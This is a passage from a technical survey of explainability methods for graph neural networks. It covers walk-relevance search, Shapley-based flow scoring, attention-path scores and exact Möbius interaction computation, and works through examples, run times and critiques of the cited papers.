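The choice in step 3 is always right if all neurons of a node pass on their relevance in the same way, a condition Xiong and colleagues call column similarity. The shares between two connected nodes form a matrix in which each column shows what one neuron of the upper node passes to the neurons of the lower node. If the columns are identical, only the upper node's total relevance matters, so the largest total is the best choice. In the example, v2's two neurons violate the condition because they pass their relevance to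 different nodes.

AMP-ave doesn't take absolute values, because summing them over neurons can give a very different total from summing the signed values. It relies on the totals in step 2 rarely being negative, which depends on γ. With γ = 0 on BA-2motif, 4.1% of the totals were negative, 3.7% were positive, and the rest were zero. With γ = 0.2, 2.8% were negative and 6.4% were positive.

AMP-ave also needs much less memory than EMP-neu. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and 32 neurons per node, the full set of shares for one layer contains about a billion numbers. AMP-ave can instead work directly from the edge weights, node states and learned weights, which together contain about a million numbers.

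### How accurate the approximate search is

To test AMP-ave, Xiong and colleagues took ten correctly classified graphs from each of four datasets: BA-2motif, MUTAG, Mutagenicity and Graph-SST2. They found the true top walks by exhaustive search and compared them with AMP-ave's ranking. The two generally agreed well when γ was at least 0.2, but they agreed poorly when γ was 0.

Xiong and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because GNN-LRP rarely uses γ = 0 for graph networks. But it matters for molecular networks such as SchNet, where γ has to be 0.

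They also measured column similarity directly, using the recommended setting in which γ falls from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last. The average cosine similarity between a column and the mean of all columns was above 0.8 on every dataset. How strongly this shows that the columns are alike depends on how many neurons are active. Two columns with nothing in common, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a similarity of 0.71 with their mean. For 20 such columns it would be only 0.22, so 0.8 would be much stronger evidence that the columns are alike.

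Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that AMP-ave has no accuracy guarantee. They tested it on 40 graphs with three-layer networks, so the results provide little evidence about its accuracy in deeper networks, where the search makes more choices that could be wrong. They suggest grouping neurons that pass on relevance in similar ways and treating each group separately. This would make the approximation more accurate, but the amount of computation would again grow exponentially with depth. For instance, using three groups per node in a four-layer network would multiply the computation by 3⁴ = 81.

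### Run times on a graph with 1,000 nodes

The largest test in the same paper uses a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people. A four-layer network predicts who will be infected, and each walk is a possible route of infection. Xiong and colleagues report these times, in seconds:

| Method | BA-2motif (25 nodes) | Infection (1,000 nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, top walk | 0.003 | 0.137 |
| AMP-ave, top 25 walks | 0.123 | 1.217 |
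| AMP-ave, top 1,000 walks | 2.574 | 86.006 |
| Integrated gradients for edges | 0.124 | 0.514 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.371 | 60.621 |
| GNN-LRP, exhaustive | 15.879 | more than 10¹¹ (estimated) |

The last figure, more than 3,000 years, greatly exaggerates the difficulty of an exhaustive search. Xiong and colleagues define the search space as all sequences of five nodes, connected or not, and 1,000 nodes have 10¹⁵ of these. The infection graph has only about 4,000 directed edges, so each node has about five connections, including one to itself. This leaves roughly 620,000 actual walks, of which about 620 end at any particular node. At the estimate's implied speed of about 0.1 ms per sequence, scoring all these walks would take about a minute, and scoring the 620 that matter for one person's prediction would take less than a second.

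AMP-ave is therefore fast on this graph, but it becomes necessary only when the network is deeper or the graph is denser. About 10 million walks would end at each node with ten layers, and about 6 million with four layers and 50 connections per node.

### A later speed-up

In 2025, He and colleagues made the search faster by checking only pairs of nodes connected by an edge. The time to find the top walk then grows with the number of nodes plus edges, M + |E|, instead of M². On the infection graph, this reduces the number of pairs checked per layer from a million to about 5,000. The same bound applies to AMP-ave and EMP-neu if they also check only connected pairs.

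They also claim that their algorithm finds the most relevant node-level walk exactly in any graph network without skip connections (links that bypass a layer). The published algorithm doesn't support this claim, because it still keeps only one continuation for each node copy. In the v2 example, it would keep v3 and return a walk with a relevance of 1.5, although the best walk has a relevance of 2.

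In He and colleagues' experiment on a similar infection task, the new algorithm recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. Both took about 8 seconds on average, including the time to compute gradients. But the experiment used plain gradients, which correspond to γ = 0, the setting in which AMP-ave had already performed poorly. It therefore doesn't show whether the new algorithm is more accurate at the values of γ that GNN-LRP normally uses.

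## Scoring message flows by removal, by training and from attention

GNN-LRP scores a walk by tracing the output back through the network. FlowX, by Gui and colleagues, scores message flows, which are the same objects as walks. It removes parts of the computation, records how the output changes, and then adjusts the scores by training. GAtt applies only to attention-based networks and calculates its scores from the attention weights.

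### The Shapley value with walks as players

FlowX takes its idea of a fair score from cooperative game theory. In a cooperative game, a function v gives the payoff v(S) that each group of players S can achieve. With n players in a set N, the Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The last factor is what player i adds to the group S. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore averages player i's contribution over all joining orders.

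The Shapley value is the only division that always satisfies four conditions:

- The values add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Two players who contribute equally to every group get equal values.
- A player who never changes the payoff gets 0.
- If two games are added together, each player's values add up too.

In FlowX, the players are walks, and v(S) is the network's output when only the walks in S carry information. The three-node chain is linear, so each walk adds the same amount whichever walks are already present. A→B→C adds 1 and C→B→C adds 2, so their Shapley values are 1 and 2, the same as their GNN-LRP scores.

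Shapley values and GNN-LRP differ when a neuron applies a ReLU. Suppose walk A contributes 3 to the neuron's input and walk B contributes −1. Walk A changes the output by 3 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second. Walk B changes it by 0 if it is added first, because ReLU turns −1 into 0, and by −1 if it is added second. Averaged over the two orders, these changes give Shapley values of 2.5 for A and −0.5 for B. GNN-LRP gives 3 and −1 with γ = 0, and 2.4 and −0.4 with γ = 1.

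### Why a single walk can't be removed

Calculating these values exactly would require the output for every set of walks, and the chain's 17 walks form 131,072 sets. The larger problem is that the network can't produce most of these outputs.

An ordinary forward pass can only remove layer edges, and a layer edge usually carries several walks. Removing A→B in layer 1 stops three walks, and so does removing B→C in layer 2, so A→B→C can't be removed on its own. The chain's 14 layer edges allow at most 16,384 combinations of removals, so at least seven-eighths of the sets of walks can't be removed this way.

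The reason is that B has only one state after layer 1. Removing A→B→C while keeping A→B→A would require B to send C a state without A's information and send A a state with it. In the unrolled network, which He and colleagues call the computation graph, all walks that pass through a node at the same layer share one copy of it. In a computation tree, B has a separate copy for each place its state goes, and each leaf belongs to one walk. Running the network on such a tree would allow individual walks to be removed, but the tree grows as fast as the number of walks.

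### Sampling by removing layer edges

FlowX approximates the Shapley values with removals that the network does allow:

1. Put all layer edges in a random order.
2. Remove them one at a time and run the network after each removal.
3. Each removal stops the remaining walks that use that layer edge. Divide the change in the output equally among them.
4. Repeat this for about 50 random orders and average each walk's scores.

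Within each order, the changes add up to the difference between the full output and the output with everything removed. The averages therefore add up to the same total, even if the method samples only a few orders.

The amount of computation depends on the number of layer edges. A three-layer network applied to a molecule with 62 edges has 186 layer edges, so 50 complete orders take 9,300 forward passes, and self-connections add more. This is far fewer than the number of possible sets of walks, but it is slow compared with a single backward pass.

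### What equal division assumes

Dividing a change equally is correct only if all the walks that stop together contribute the same amount. Suppose the first removal in the chain is the layer edge B→C in layer 2. The output falls by 3, so A→B→C, B→B→C and C→B→C each get a score of 1, but their actual contributions are 1, 0 and 2.

Other orders correct part of this error by separating the walks. If A→B in layer 1 goes first, for example, A→B→C no longer shares its credit with walks from B and C. But the error doesn't average out. Over all possible orders, the chain's walks get these totals:

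| Starting node | Actual contribution | Average under equal division |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.7 |
| B | 0 | 2.1 |
| C | 10 | 8.2 |

B's feature is 0, so the walks that start there carry nothing, yet they receive about a seventh of the output. Sampling more orders would only bring the scores closer to these averages. In the first of the two traffic models, the same calculation gives each working route ⅔ instead of 1 and each route that carries nothing ⅓ instead of 0. The routes are ranked correctly, which isn't possible with edge scores, but the sizes of the scores are wrong.

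Walks with opposite effects are harder to score. If two walks through a layer edge contribute 5 and −5, removing that edge changes nothing, so both get 0. Their scores then depend entirely on orders in which an earlier removal eliminates only one of them.

In a two-layer linear network, comparing joint removals with single removals avoids the problem. Removing A→B in layer 1 lowers the chain's output by 3, removing B→C in layer 2 lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 5. The overlap is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, which is exactly the contribution of A→B→C.

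### Training for necessary or sufficient explanations

FlowX starts from the sampled values, which Gui and colleagues call initial assessments, and then trains the scores to give either a necessary or a sufficient explanation. A necessary explanation consists of walks whose removal changes the prediction, and a sufficient one consists of walks that preserve the prediction on their own.

These goals can lead to different walks. Suppose a network predicts a traffic jam whenever at least one of two routes is full, and both are full. Either route is sufficient on its own. Removing only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so a necessary explanation has to include both.

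Each goal also has a trivial solution, because removing everything usually changes the prediction and keeping everything always preserves it. Training therefore has to limit how much information the explanation removes or keeps, and Gui and colleagues call their procedure information-controlled learning.

Training faces the same obstacle that led to equal division. The network accepts only one weight per layer edge, so a program must combine the walk scores into layer-edge weights before it can run the network. Many different sets of walk scores produce the same layer-edge weights and therefore the same output. In the two-layer chain, this leaves six numbers undetermined. The choice among these sets depends on the starting scores and any penalties on the walk scores themselves. Training may therefore fail to correct an error that equal division makes between walks with the same layer-edge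 sums.

Unlike Shapley values, trained scores show which walks help to meet the chosen goal, and they do not have to add up to the output.

FlowMask is a simpler variant that trains the walk mask with GNNExplainer's objective, without Shapley sampling. Because it has no sampled values to start from, it has even less information to distinguish between walk scores that produce the same layer-edge weights.

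### How FlowX performed

Gui and colleagues tested FlowX on synthetic and real graphs with GCN and GIN models, comparing it with baselines including GNNExplainer and GNN-LRP. They measured fidelity, which is how much the prediction changes when the parts ranked as important are removed, or when only those parts are kept. They conclude that FlowX and its variants improve on earlier explanations. They published the results as curves without exact values, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

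Every method's scores were converted to edge scores before the comparison. This puts the methods on the same scale but discards information about routes. The results are therefore evidence that FlowX is good at finding important edges, but much weaker evidence that it ranks walks correctly.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

Gui and colleagues also criticise the walk scores of GNN-GI and GNN-LRP. They argue that scores based on gradient times input can fail a parameter-randomisation test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and recalculates the explanation. An explanation fails if it hardly changes, because it then can't depend much on what the network learned. Gui and colleagues did not run this test on GNN-LRP. They rely on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heat maps for image networks.

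That work does include a warning that multiplying gradients by the input can leave the outline of an object visible even when the gradients are random. The graph equivalent is a node whose features are all 0, such as B in the chain. Every walk from B has a gradient-times-input score of 0 whatever the weights are, so part of the ranking stays the same when the weights are randomised. This is correct, since B's features contribute nothing in either the trained or the randomised network.

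The scores of the other walks depend on the weights. With γ = 0 and no biases, a walk's score in a ReLU network is its actual contribution to the output. If the weight of B→C in layer 2 changes from 1 to −1, so does the score of A→B→C. Replacing the weights with random ones would change such scores just as directly.

A large γ creates a different problem. It makes negative shares of relevance very small, so each neuron's relevance is divided into shares that are almost all positive and add up to 1. Repeated division of this kind mixes the relevance until it matters little where it started. For example, suppose every layer has two neurons and divides relevance as follows:

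- The first neuron sends 70% to the first neuron below and 30% to the second.
- The second neuron sends 40% to the first neuron below and 60% to the second.

Three layers down, the relevance is split 58% to 42% if it all starts at the first neuron and 56% to 44% if it all starts at the second. Randomising the top layer could therefore move all the relevance from one neuron to the other and barely change the explanation.

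With γ = 0, shares can be negative, and the scores can depend strongly on the upper layers. For example, if each neuron sends a share of 2 to its counterpart below and −1 to the other neuron, relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (14, −13) after three layers, while (0, 1) becomes (−13, 14). These scores are also noisy, which is the problem γ is meant to solve.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found the first effect in image networks in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). Of the methods with modified backward passes that they examined, including LRP, all except DeepLIFT gave explanations that didn't depend on the later layers' parameters. The criticism therefore applies more to GNN-LRP with a large γ than with γ = 0, which makes it equivalent to gradient times input.

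It is less clear how much this affects GNN-LRP in practice. Graph networks often have only two or three layers, which limits mixing, and a common setting lowers γ to 0 in the last layer. But the column similarity that Xiong and colleagues measured for their walk search is a sign of the same effect. This similarity makes the approximate search accurate and also makes the scores less sensitive to the upper layers. When a node's neurons pass on relevance in similar ways, it matters little which of them the upper layers selected.

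Binder, who had helped to develop LRP, and colleagues argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023) that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods. They showed that uninformative random heat maps easily get high scores, so passing the test is weak evidence that a method is right. They also found that neurons with large activations tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good explanation should change only partly. Failing the test is still a reason to examine a method more closely.

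### Dividing a walk's score among its steps

Some later methods use removal and Shapley values but return scores for simpler units. *Explanations of GNN on Evolving Graphs via Axiomatic Layer Edges* (Liu and Xie, 2025) explains why a prediction changes when a graph's edge weights change. For instance, a rumour detector may give an account a higher suspicion score as new posts appear.

Their method first uses DeepLIFT to calculate how much each affected walk contributes to the change. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation in the two graphs and passes the difference through the network, so the walks' contributions add up to the change in the network's raw class scores. The method then uses Shapley values to divide each walk's contribution among its changed layer edges, with the steps of that single walk as the players.

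Liu and Xie give an example with the walk K→L→J, in which both edge weights change. For one class, changing only K→L adds 0.05 to the score, changing only L→J adds 0.2, and changing both adds 0.1. The Shapley values are:

- K→L: ½ · [0.05 + (0.1 − 0.2)] = −0.025
- L→J: ½ · [0.2 + (0.1 − 0.05)] = 0.125

An equal split would give each step 0.05 and hide K→L's negative value. These calculations are exact and take little compute, because a walk in a T-layer network has at most T changed steps. A three-layer network needs at most seven nonempty combinations per walk. But the method still has to list every affected walk.

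The last step selects a small set of layer edges that, when changed to their new weights, bring the prediction as close as possible to the new one. In tests on node classification, link prediction and graph classification, this gave closer predictions than GNN-LRP, FlowX and three other methods at every explanation size except some on Pheme, a dataset of rumours. However, the other methods were designed to explain a single graph, and the comparison doesn't show how well they do that. A version without the Shapley step is a more informative comparison, and it did worse throughout, with the largest gaps on Pheme and Weibo. Liu and Xie conclude that the Shapley value divides the credit fairly, although the test measured only how well the selected edges reproduced the new prediction.

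Feng and colleagues criticize FlowX for being slow and for treating walks in isolation from the surrounding graph. Their method, FSX, ranks the layer edges, keeps the top 20%, and then samples 100 orders of the nodes those edges connect. They say the ranking takes a single forward pass, but their published algorithm runs the network again for every layer edge. That would be 186 runs for the 62-edge molecule, still far fewer than FlowX's 9,300.

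FSX gives a group of nodes more weight if it contains many of the layer edges from the first stage. It applies these weights both to the group's payoff and to the average over orders. Since each node's average uses different weights, the final scores, unlike true Shapley values, don't have to add up to the payoff of the whole group.

Feng and colleagues report better fidelity in less time than FlowX, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphEXT, a Shapley-based method, on two molecule datasets and two sentiment datasets. They tested only a three-layer GIN, didn't compare against GNN-LRP, and published the results as plots. They also describe an especially large advantage on synthetic datasets, although all four datasets are real.

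### Scores from attention weights

In a graph attention network (GAT), each node assigns an attention weight to every incoming edge, including its self-connection, and these weights add up to 1. Researchers had often used attention as an explanation by averaging an edge's weights over all layers. Shin and colleagues argue that this leaves out how later layers use the information. An edge may have a high weight in the first layer but lead to a node whose messages get very little weight in the next.

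Their method, GAtt, multiplies each attention weight by the weights on the rest of the path to the target node. For target node v, the score of the edge from i to j is

φ_ij = Σ_{m=1}^{L} [A(L) · … · A(m+1)]_{vj} · [A(m)]_{ji},

where L is the number of layers and A(m) is the matrix of attention weights in layer m. The product in the first bracket adds up all paths from j to v through the remaining layers. For the last layer it is the identity matrix, because no further steps remain.

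In the infection network with target node 27, the edge from node 40 to node 27 occurs twice in the computation tree. In layer 2 it has a weight of 0.25 and leads directly to the target. In layer 1 it has a weight of 0.9, but the information then passes through node 27's self-connection, which has a weight of 0.25. The GAtt score is 0.25 + 0.9 · 0.25 = 0.475. Averaging the edge's two weights would give (0.25 + 0.9)/2 = 0.575, but this ignores the weight of the self-connection.

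If each complete walk is scored by the product of its attention weights, an edge's GAtt score is the sum of these scores over every walk and layer in which the edge occurs. Different routes can have the same sums, so GAtt has the same limitation as other edge scores.

GAtt also doesn't divide the output among the edges. The attention products of all walks to a target add up to 1, and GAtt counts each walk once per layer, so the edge scores in a two-layer network always add up to 2. The formula contains no node features and no class, so an edge from a node whose features are all 0 can get a high score, and the score can't show that an edge counts against the prediction.

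To test GAtt, Shin and colleagues chose 100 target nodes from each of seven real datasets, six smaller ones and the large Arxiv citation network. They weakened one edge at a time and calculated the correlation between the edge's score and the drop in the model's confidence. For two- and three-layer GATs, GAtt's correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for average attention. For GATv2, a revised version of the architecture, GAtt's correlations were much lower, from 0.03 to 0.27. On one dataset, random scores did slightly better than GAtt with a three-layer GATv2.

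The way they weakened edges may have affected these results. Deleting an edge could produce a graph unlike those in the training data, so they set its attention coefficient to 0 before the softmax, which turns coefficients into weights. But a coefficient of 0 doesn't produce a weight of 0. If a node has two incoming edges with coefficients −1 and 0, the first has a weight of 0.27, and setting its coefficient to 0 raises the weight to 0.5. Taken literally, the procedure strengthens some edges.

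A second test used synthetic graphs with known explanations. In BA-Shapes, the correct edges form a house-shaped motif, and in Infection they form the path from an infected node to the target. The table shows the probability that a correct edge scores higher than an incorrect one; random scores would give about 0.5. All networks had three layers.

| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
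|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Average attention | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Gradient | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PGExplainer | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

GAtt's advantage is clearest on Infection, where the correct answer is a route and the weights along it matter. On BA-Shapes, a plain gradient did about as well, and FastDnX, which is not in the table, did better, scoring 0.99 for both networks. GAtt also tended to favour the house edges closest to the target, although every edge of the house was equally part of the correct answer.

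Shin and colleagues then removed GAtt's two main features one at a time. For a three-layer GAT on the PubMed citation network, leaving out the multiplication along paths lowered the correlation with confidence from 0.85 to 0.42, while averaging over an edge's occurrences instead of adding them lowered it only to 0.83. For a two-layer GAT on Citeseer, another citation network, averaging lowered the correlation more, from 0.85 to 0.48, while leaving out the multiplication lowered it only to 0.81.

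## Interactions among sets of nodes

Walk scores don't isolate the joint effect of two messages that reach a node in the same layer. Suppose a one-layer network on the three-node chain A–B–C adds each node's feature to its neighbors' features, subtracts 2, and applies a ReLU. With features 1, 0 and 2, B computes ReLU(1 + 0 + 2 − 2) = 1, and A and C both compute 0, so the output is 1. Setting either A's or C's feature to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the prediction depends on A and C together.

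A score for the unordered set {A, C} can express this effect. Methods that score sets usually treat the nodes as players in a cooperative game, in which v(S) is the network's output when only the nodes in S are present.

### Möbius and Shapley interactions

The Möbius interaction of a set S is the part of its joint effect that none of its smaller subsets accounts for:

m(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} · v(T).

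The interaction between two nodes A and B is v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅). In the one-layer example, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for {A, C}, and it is 0 for every other set.

The interactions of all subsets of a set T, including the empty set, add up to v(T). Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* that no other measure has this property. The two-layer chain with output 15 shows how the calculation works. In this example, an absent node is deleted along with its edges.

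| Nodes present | Output | Möbius interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| A, B | 4 | 4 − 1 − 0 = 3 |
| B, C | 8 | 8 − 0 − 2 = 6 |
| A, C | 3 | 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 |
| A, B, C | 15 | 15 − 1 − 2 − 3 − 6 = 3 |

A graph with 30 nodes has more than a billion sets of nodes, too many to read. Shapley interactions score only sets of up to k nodes and divide the interactions of larger sets among them. This leaves 30 scores when k = 1, 465 when k = 2 and 4,525 when k = 3. With k = 1, the scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which divide each interaction equally among its members. For example, if node A has an interaction of 1 alone, 3 in a pair and 3 in a set of three, it gets 1 + 3/2 + 3/3 = 3.5. With k equal to the number of nodes, the scores are the Möbius interactions.

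Several rules exist for the orders in between. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the Möbius interactions of sets with fewer than k nodes and divides those of larger sets equally among their subsets of size k. k-SII starts from the Shapley interaction index. For k = 2, this index gives each pair its own interaction plus half of every three-node interaction that contains it, a third of every four-node one, and so on. k-SII then gives each node its Shapley value minus half the sum of the scores of the pairs that contain it.

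| | A | B | C | AB | BC | AC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6 | | | | |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | |
| 2-SII | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | |
| Möbius interactions | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Every row adds up to 15, but the shorter summaries can mislead. Both order-2 rules give the pair A and C a positive score because they assign it a share of the three-node interaction, although A and C have no joint effect without B. 2-SII also gives B a negative score, although no set in this game has a negative interaction.

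### Masking a node or deleting it

A method can mask a node instead of deleting it, keeping the node and its edges but replacing its features with baseline values. With a baseline of 0, the two-layer chain has only two nonzero interactions, A = 5 and C = 10. The output is linear in the features, so the effect of one feature never depends on another. Masking B changes nothing because B still passes messages.

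Under deletion, the interaction for a set S is the total relevance of the walks that visit every node in S and no others. The output for S is the total relevance of all walks that stay inside S, and the Möbius formula removes those that stay inside a smaller subset. The 3 for {A, B} comes from A→A→B, A→B→A and A→B→B, which score 1 each. The 3 for {A, B, C} comes from A→B→C, which scores 1, and C→B→A, which scores 2. The set scores don't preserve the order of the steps, so they can't show how much of this 3 went from A to C and how much went from C to A.

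This match was calculated for a linear network without rescaling. If the chain rescaled its edge weights, the interactions under deletion would be 1 for A, 2 for C, 0 for both {A, B} and {B, C}, and −0.23 for all three nodes. The walks that visit exactly A and B would still have a total relevance of 0.51, which no longer matches their interaction because deletion changes the remaining weights. Masking leaves those weights unchanged and gives interactions of 0.92 for A and 1.85 for C.

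The choice between deletion and masking also determines whether set scores can distinguish the two traffic models, which send signals from v1 and v5 through v2 to different destinations. Under deletion, model 1 has an interaction of 1 for {v1, v2, v3} and another for {v5, v2, v4}, while model 2 has them for {v1, v2, v4} and {v5, v2, v3}. If only v1 and v5 start with nonzero features, masking gives 1 to each of those two nodes in both models, so the explanation doesn't show the routes.

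Masking can still reveal joint effects in a nonlinear network. In the one-layer example at the start of this section, it gives {A, C} an interaction of 1. Deletion assigns that 1 to {A, B, C} instead, because A's and C's messages can't be combined without B. "Interaction" is therefore defined only once we specify what removing a node does. Masking tests whether the network's output depends on a node's features, while deletion also tests whether it depends on the node as a link between others.

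Masking also requires choosing a baseline. Muschalik and colleagues propose using the average of the graph's node features. In the two-layer chain that average is 1, so the output with every node masked is 17. The interactions become 0 for A, −7 for B and 5 for C. A's value is 0 because its feature equals the average, and B's is negative because its feature is below the average.

In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) compared three baselines on small molecules. Across the possible sets of masked atoms, the standard deviation of the network's output averaged 0.20 with the average baseline, 0.24 with zeros and 6.45 with ones. They describe single-node scores as robust to the choice of baseline, but they tested how accurately their method recovered the exact scores for each baseline, not whether the scores for different baselines agreed.

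### Why most interactions are zero

Calculating every Möbius interaction normally takes one run of the network for each of the 2^n sets of nodes. GraphSHAP-IQ, the method of Muschalik and colleagues, avoids most of these runs without approximating. It masks features and uses the network's raw score for the predicted class, before any conversion to a probability. The argument has three steps:

1. After ℓ layers, a node's state depends only on nodes at most ℓ edges away, which form its receptive field. Masking any other node leaves the state unchanged.
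2. Suppose a set S contains a node j outside the receptive field of node i. The subsets of S can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in whether they contain j. Node i's state is the same for both, but the Möbius formula gives them opposite signs. Everything cancels, so S has no interaction in node i's state.
3. If the network adds or averages the final node states and then applies a linear output layer, the interaction of S in the prediction is a weighted sum of its interactions in those states. It is therefore zero unless S fits entirely inside at least one node's receptive field.

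GraphSHAP-IQ runs the network once for each set of nodes that fits inside a receptive field, calculates the Möbius interactions and converts them to whatever order the user wants. The number of runs is at most n · 2^r, where n is the number of nodes in the graph and r is the size of the largest receptive field. This bound still grows exponentially, but with the size of a neighbourhood instead of the whole graph.

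For a two-layer network on a path of 30 nodes, each receptive field contains at most five consecutive nodes. Only 432 of the roughly one billion sets of nodes fit inside a receptive field. In the three-node chain, limiting the sets this way doesn't reduce their number, because B's receptive field covers the whole graph after one layer.

### What GraphSHAP-IQ found and what it cost

Muschalik and colleagues' main example is a molecule with 30 atoms that a network correctly classified as mutagenic. GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs instead of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion). The scores highlighted the molecule's NO₂ groups, which chemists associate with mutagenicity. The largest contributions came from interactions between nitrogen and oxygen atoms, not from the nitrogen atoms alone.

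They also calculated the number of runs needed for eight chemical datasets. For six of these, the table shows the approximate factor by which GraphSHAP-IQ reduced that number.

| Dataset | Average nodes | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10² |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² |
| ENZYMES | 32.6 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10³ |
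| BZR | 35.8 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |

The savings were largest for BZR and COX2, the datasets with the smallest share of possible edges. Many graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 runs with one or two layers. But a large reduction doesn't always make the calculation feasible, since a billion runs would still be too many after a hundredfold reduction. For graphs with very large receptive fields, the researchers used the theoretical upper bound instead of counting the sets.

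Heidari and Rabusseau found that GraphSHAP-IQ becomes impractical as receptive fields grow. A Mutagenicity graph whose largest receptive field had 12 nodes took 3.6 seconds. A graph whose largest field had 16 nodes took 171 seconds and 86,319 runs, and one whose largest field had 17 took 928 seconds and 286,782 runs. From 16 to 17 nodes, the time grew faster than the number of runs. Muschalik and colleagues had found that time grew in proportion to runs, but they tested only molecules that needed fewer than 10,000 runs. On PROTEINS, whose graphs have up to 620 nodes, Heidari and Rabusseau could apply the method to fewer than 30% of the graphs.

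When exact calculation takes too much computation, GraphSHAP-IQ can limit the size of the sets it evaluates. It calculates the smaller interactions exactly and assigns what remains to whole receptive fields, so the scores still add up to the prediction. This worked better than general sampling methods when most of the interactions involved few nodes. Muschalik and colleagues also improved the sampling methods by leaving out the interactions that had to be zero.

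The exact scores for benzene show why someone might want to measure interactions among large sets of nodes. A benzene ring consists of six carbon atoms, so a network that recognises the whole ring should respond to all six together. In a three-layer network, the largest positive Möbius interaction for a 21-atom molecule containing a benzene ring was the one among the six ring atoms. With two layers and a linear readout, this interaction would be zero, because opposite atoms in the ring are three edges apart and no receptive field contains all six. Yet a two-layer GCN classified 88.6% of the benzene dataset correctly, compared with 90.4% for a three-layer GCN. Most of these molecules can therefore be classified without a joint response to the whole ring.

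Pyridine has the same ring as benzene but with one carbon replaced by nitrogen, and the network correctly classified it as not benzene. The Shapley values highlighted the nitrogen atom. In the Shapley–Taylor scores of order 2, the nitrogen's individual score was 0, and its effect appeared in the scores for its pairs with the neighbouring carbons. Muschalik and colleagues think these pair scores probably include shares of larger interactions, which the order-2 summary can't separate.

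### Learning an approximation of the game

Heidari and Rabusseau's method, TN-SHAP-G, replaces the exact calculation with a learned approximation of v(S). It runs the network on a sample of node sets and fits a small model to the results. This model has one table of numbers per node, and links between the tables of neighbouring nodes carry joint effects. Wider links can represent more complex interactions but need more training data. Once the model is trained, the method calculates Shapley values and interactions from it without running the original network again.

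On small molecules, the average cosine similarity to the exact scores was more than 0.99 for single nodes and about 0.96 to 0.97 for pairs. For triples of nodes that form triangles, it was only 0.48 with the basic sampling procedure but rose to 0.91 when the sample included more sets chosen around those triangles. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that if every approximated output is within ε of the true one, a Shapley value is off by at most 2ε and an interaction of k nodes by at most 2^k · ε, so small errors in the outputs can become large errors in the scores for bigger sets.

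The approximation also worked better for masking than for deletion. On 15 molecules with at most 14 atoms, the similarity for pairs was 0.991 under masking and 0.886 under deletion, even though the deletion model had wider links. Heidari and Rabusseau attribute the difference to deletion changing the routes along which messages travel. These scores don't measure which kind of removal gives the more useful explanation.

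TN-SHAP-G produced explanations for every PROTEINS graph. For the largest ones, it first merged the nodes into 12 to 18 regions, and no exact scores were available to check the results. GraphSHAP-IQ was faster for a single explanation on all 20 small molecules tested. Over 50 repeated requests for the same graph, TN-SHAP-G was faster on most of them, but that comparison counts GraphSHAP-IQ's full running time for every request. A user could instead store GraphSHAP-IQ's Möbius interactions and convert them again each time.

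### Interactions beyond the receptive field

GraphSHAP-IQ's argument fails if the readout isn't linear. Suppose two distant parts of a graph each contribute 1, and the readout computes ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. Removing either part lowers the output to 0, so the two interact even though no message can travel between them.

Muschalik and colleagues trained two versions of a two-layer GCN on Mutagenicity, one with a linear readout and one with a small neural network as its readout. The two had similar accuracy, but in the example they show, the second had substantially different Möbius interactions, including some between nodes that shared no receptive field. The lower-order scores were more alike, and both networks' scores pointed to the NO₂ group. A user who wants only node or pair scores may therefore notice little difference, but a method that assumes all distant interactions are zero would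 miss part of how the second network works.

Using probabilities instead of raw scores has the same effect. If two distant groups of atoms each raise a raw score by 2, starting from 0, their effects add up. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5 with neither group, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. The interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.5 = −0.28, which comes entirely from the conversion to probabilities.

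### Searching for one important subgraph

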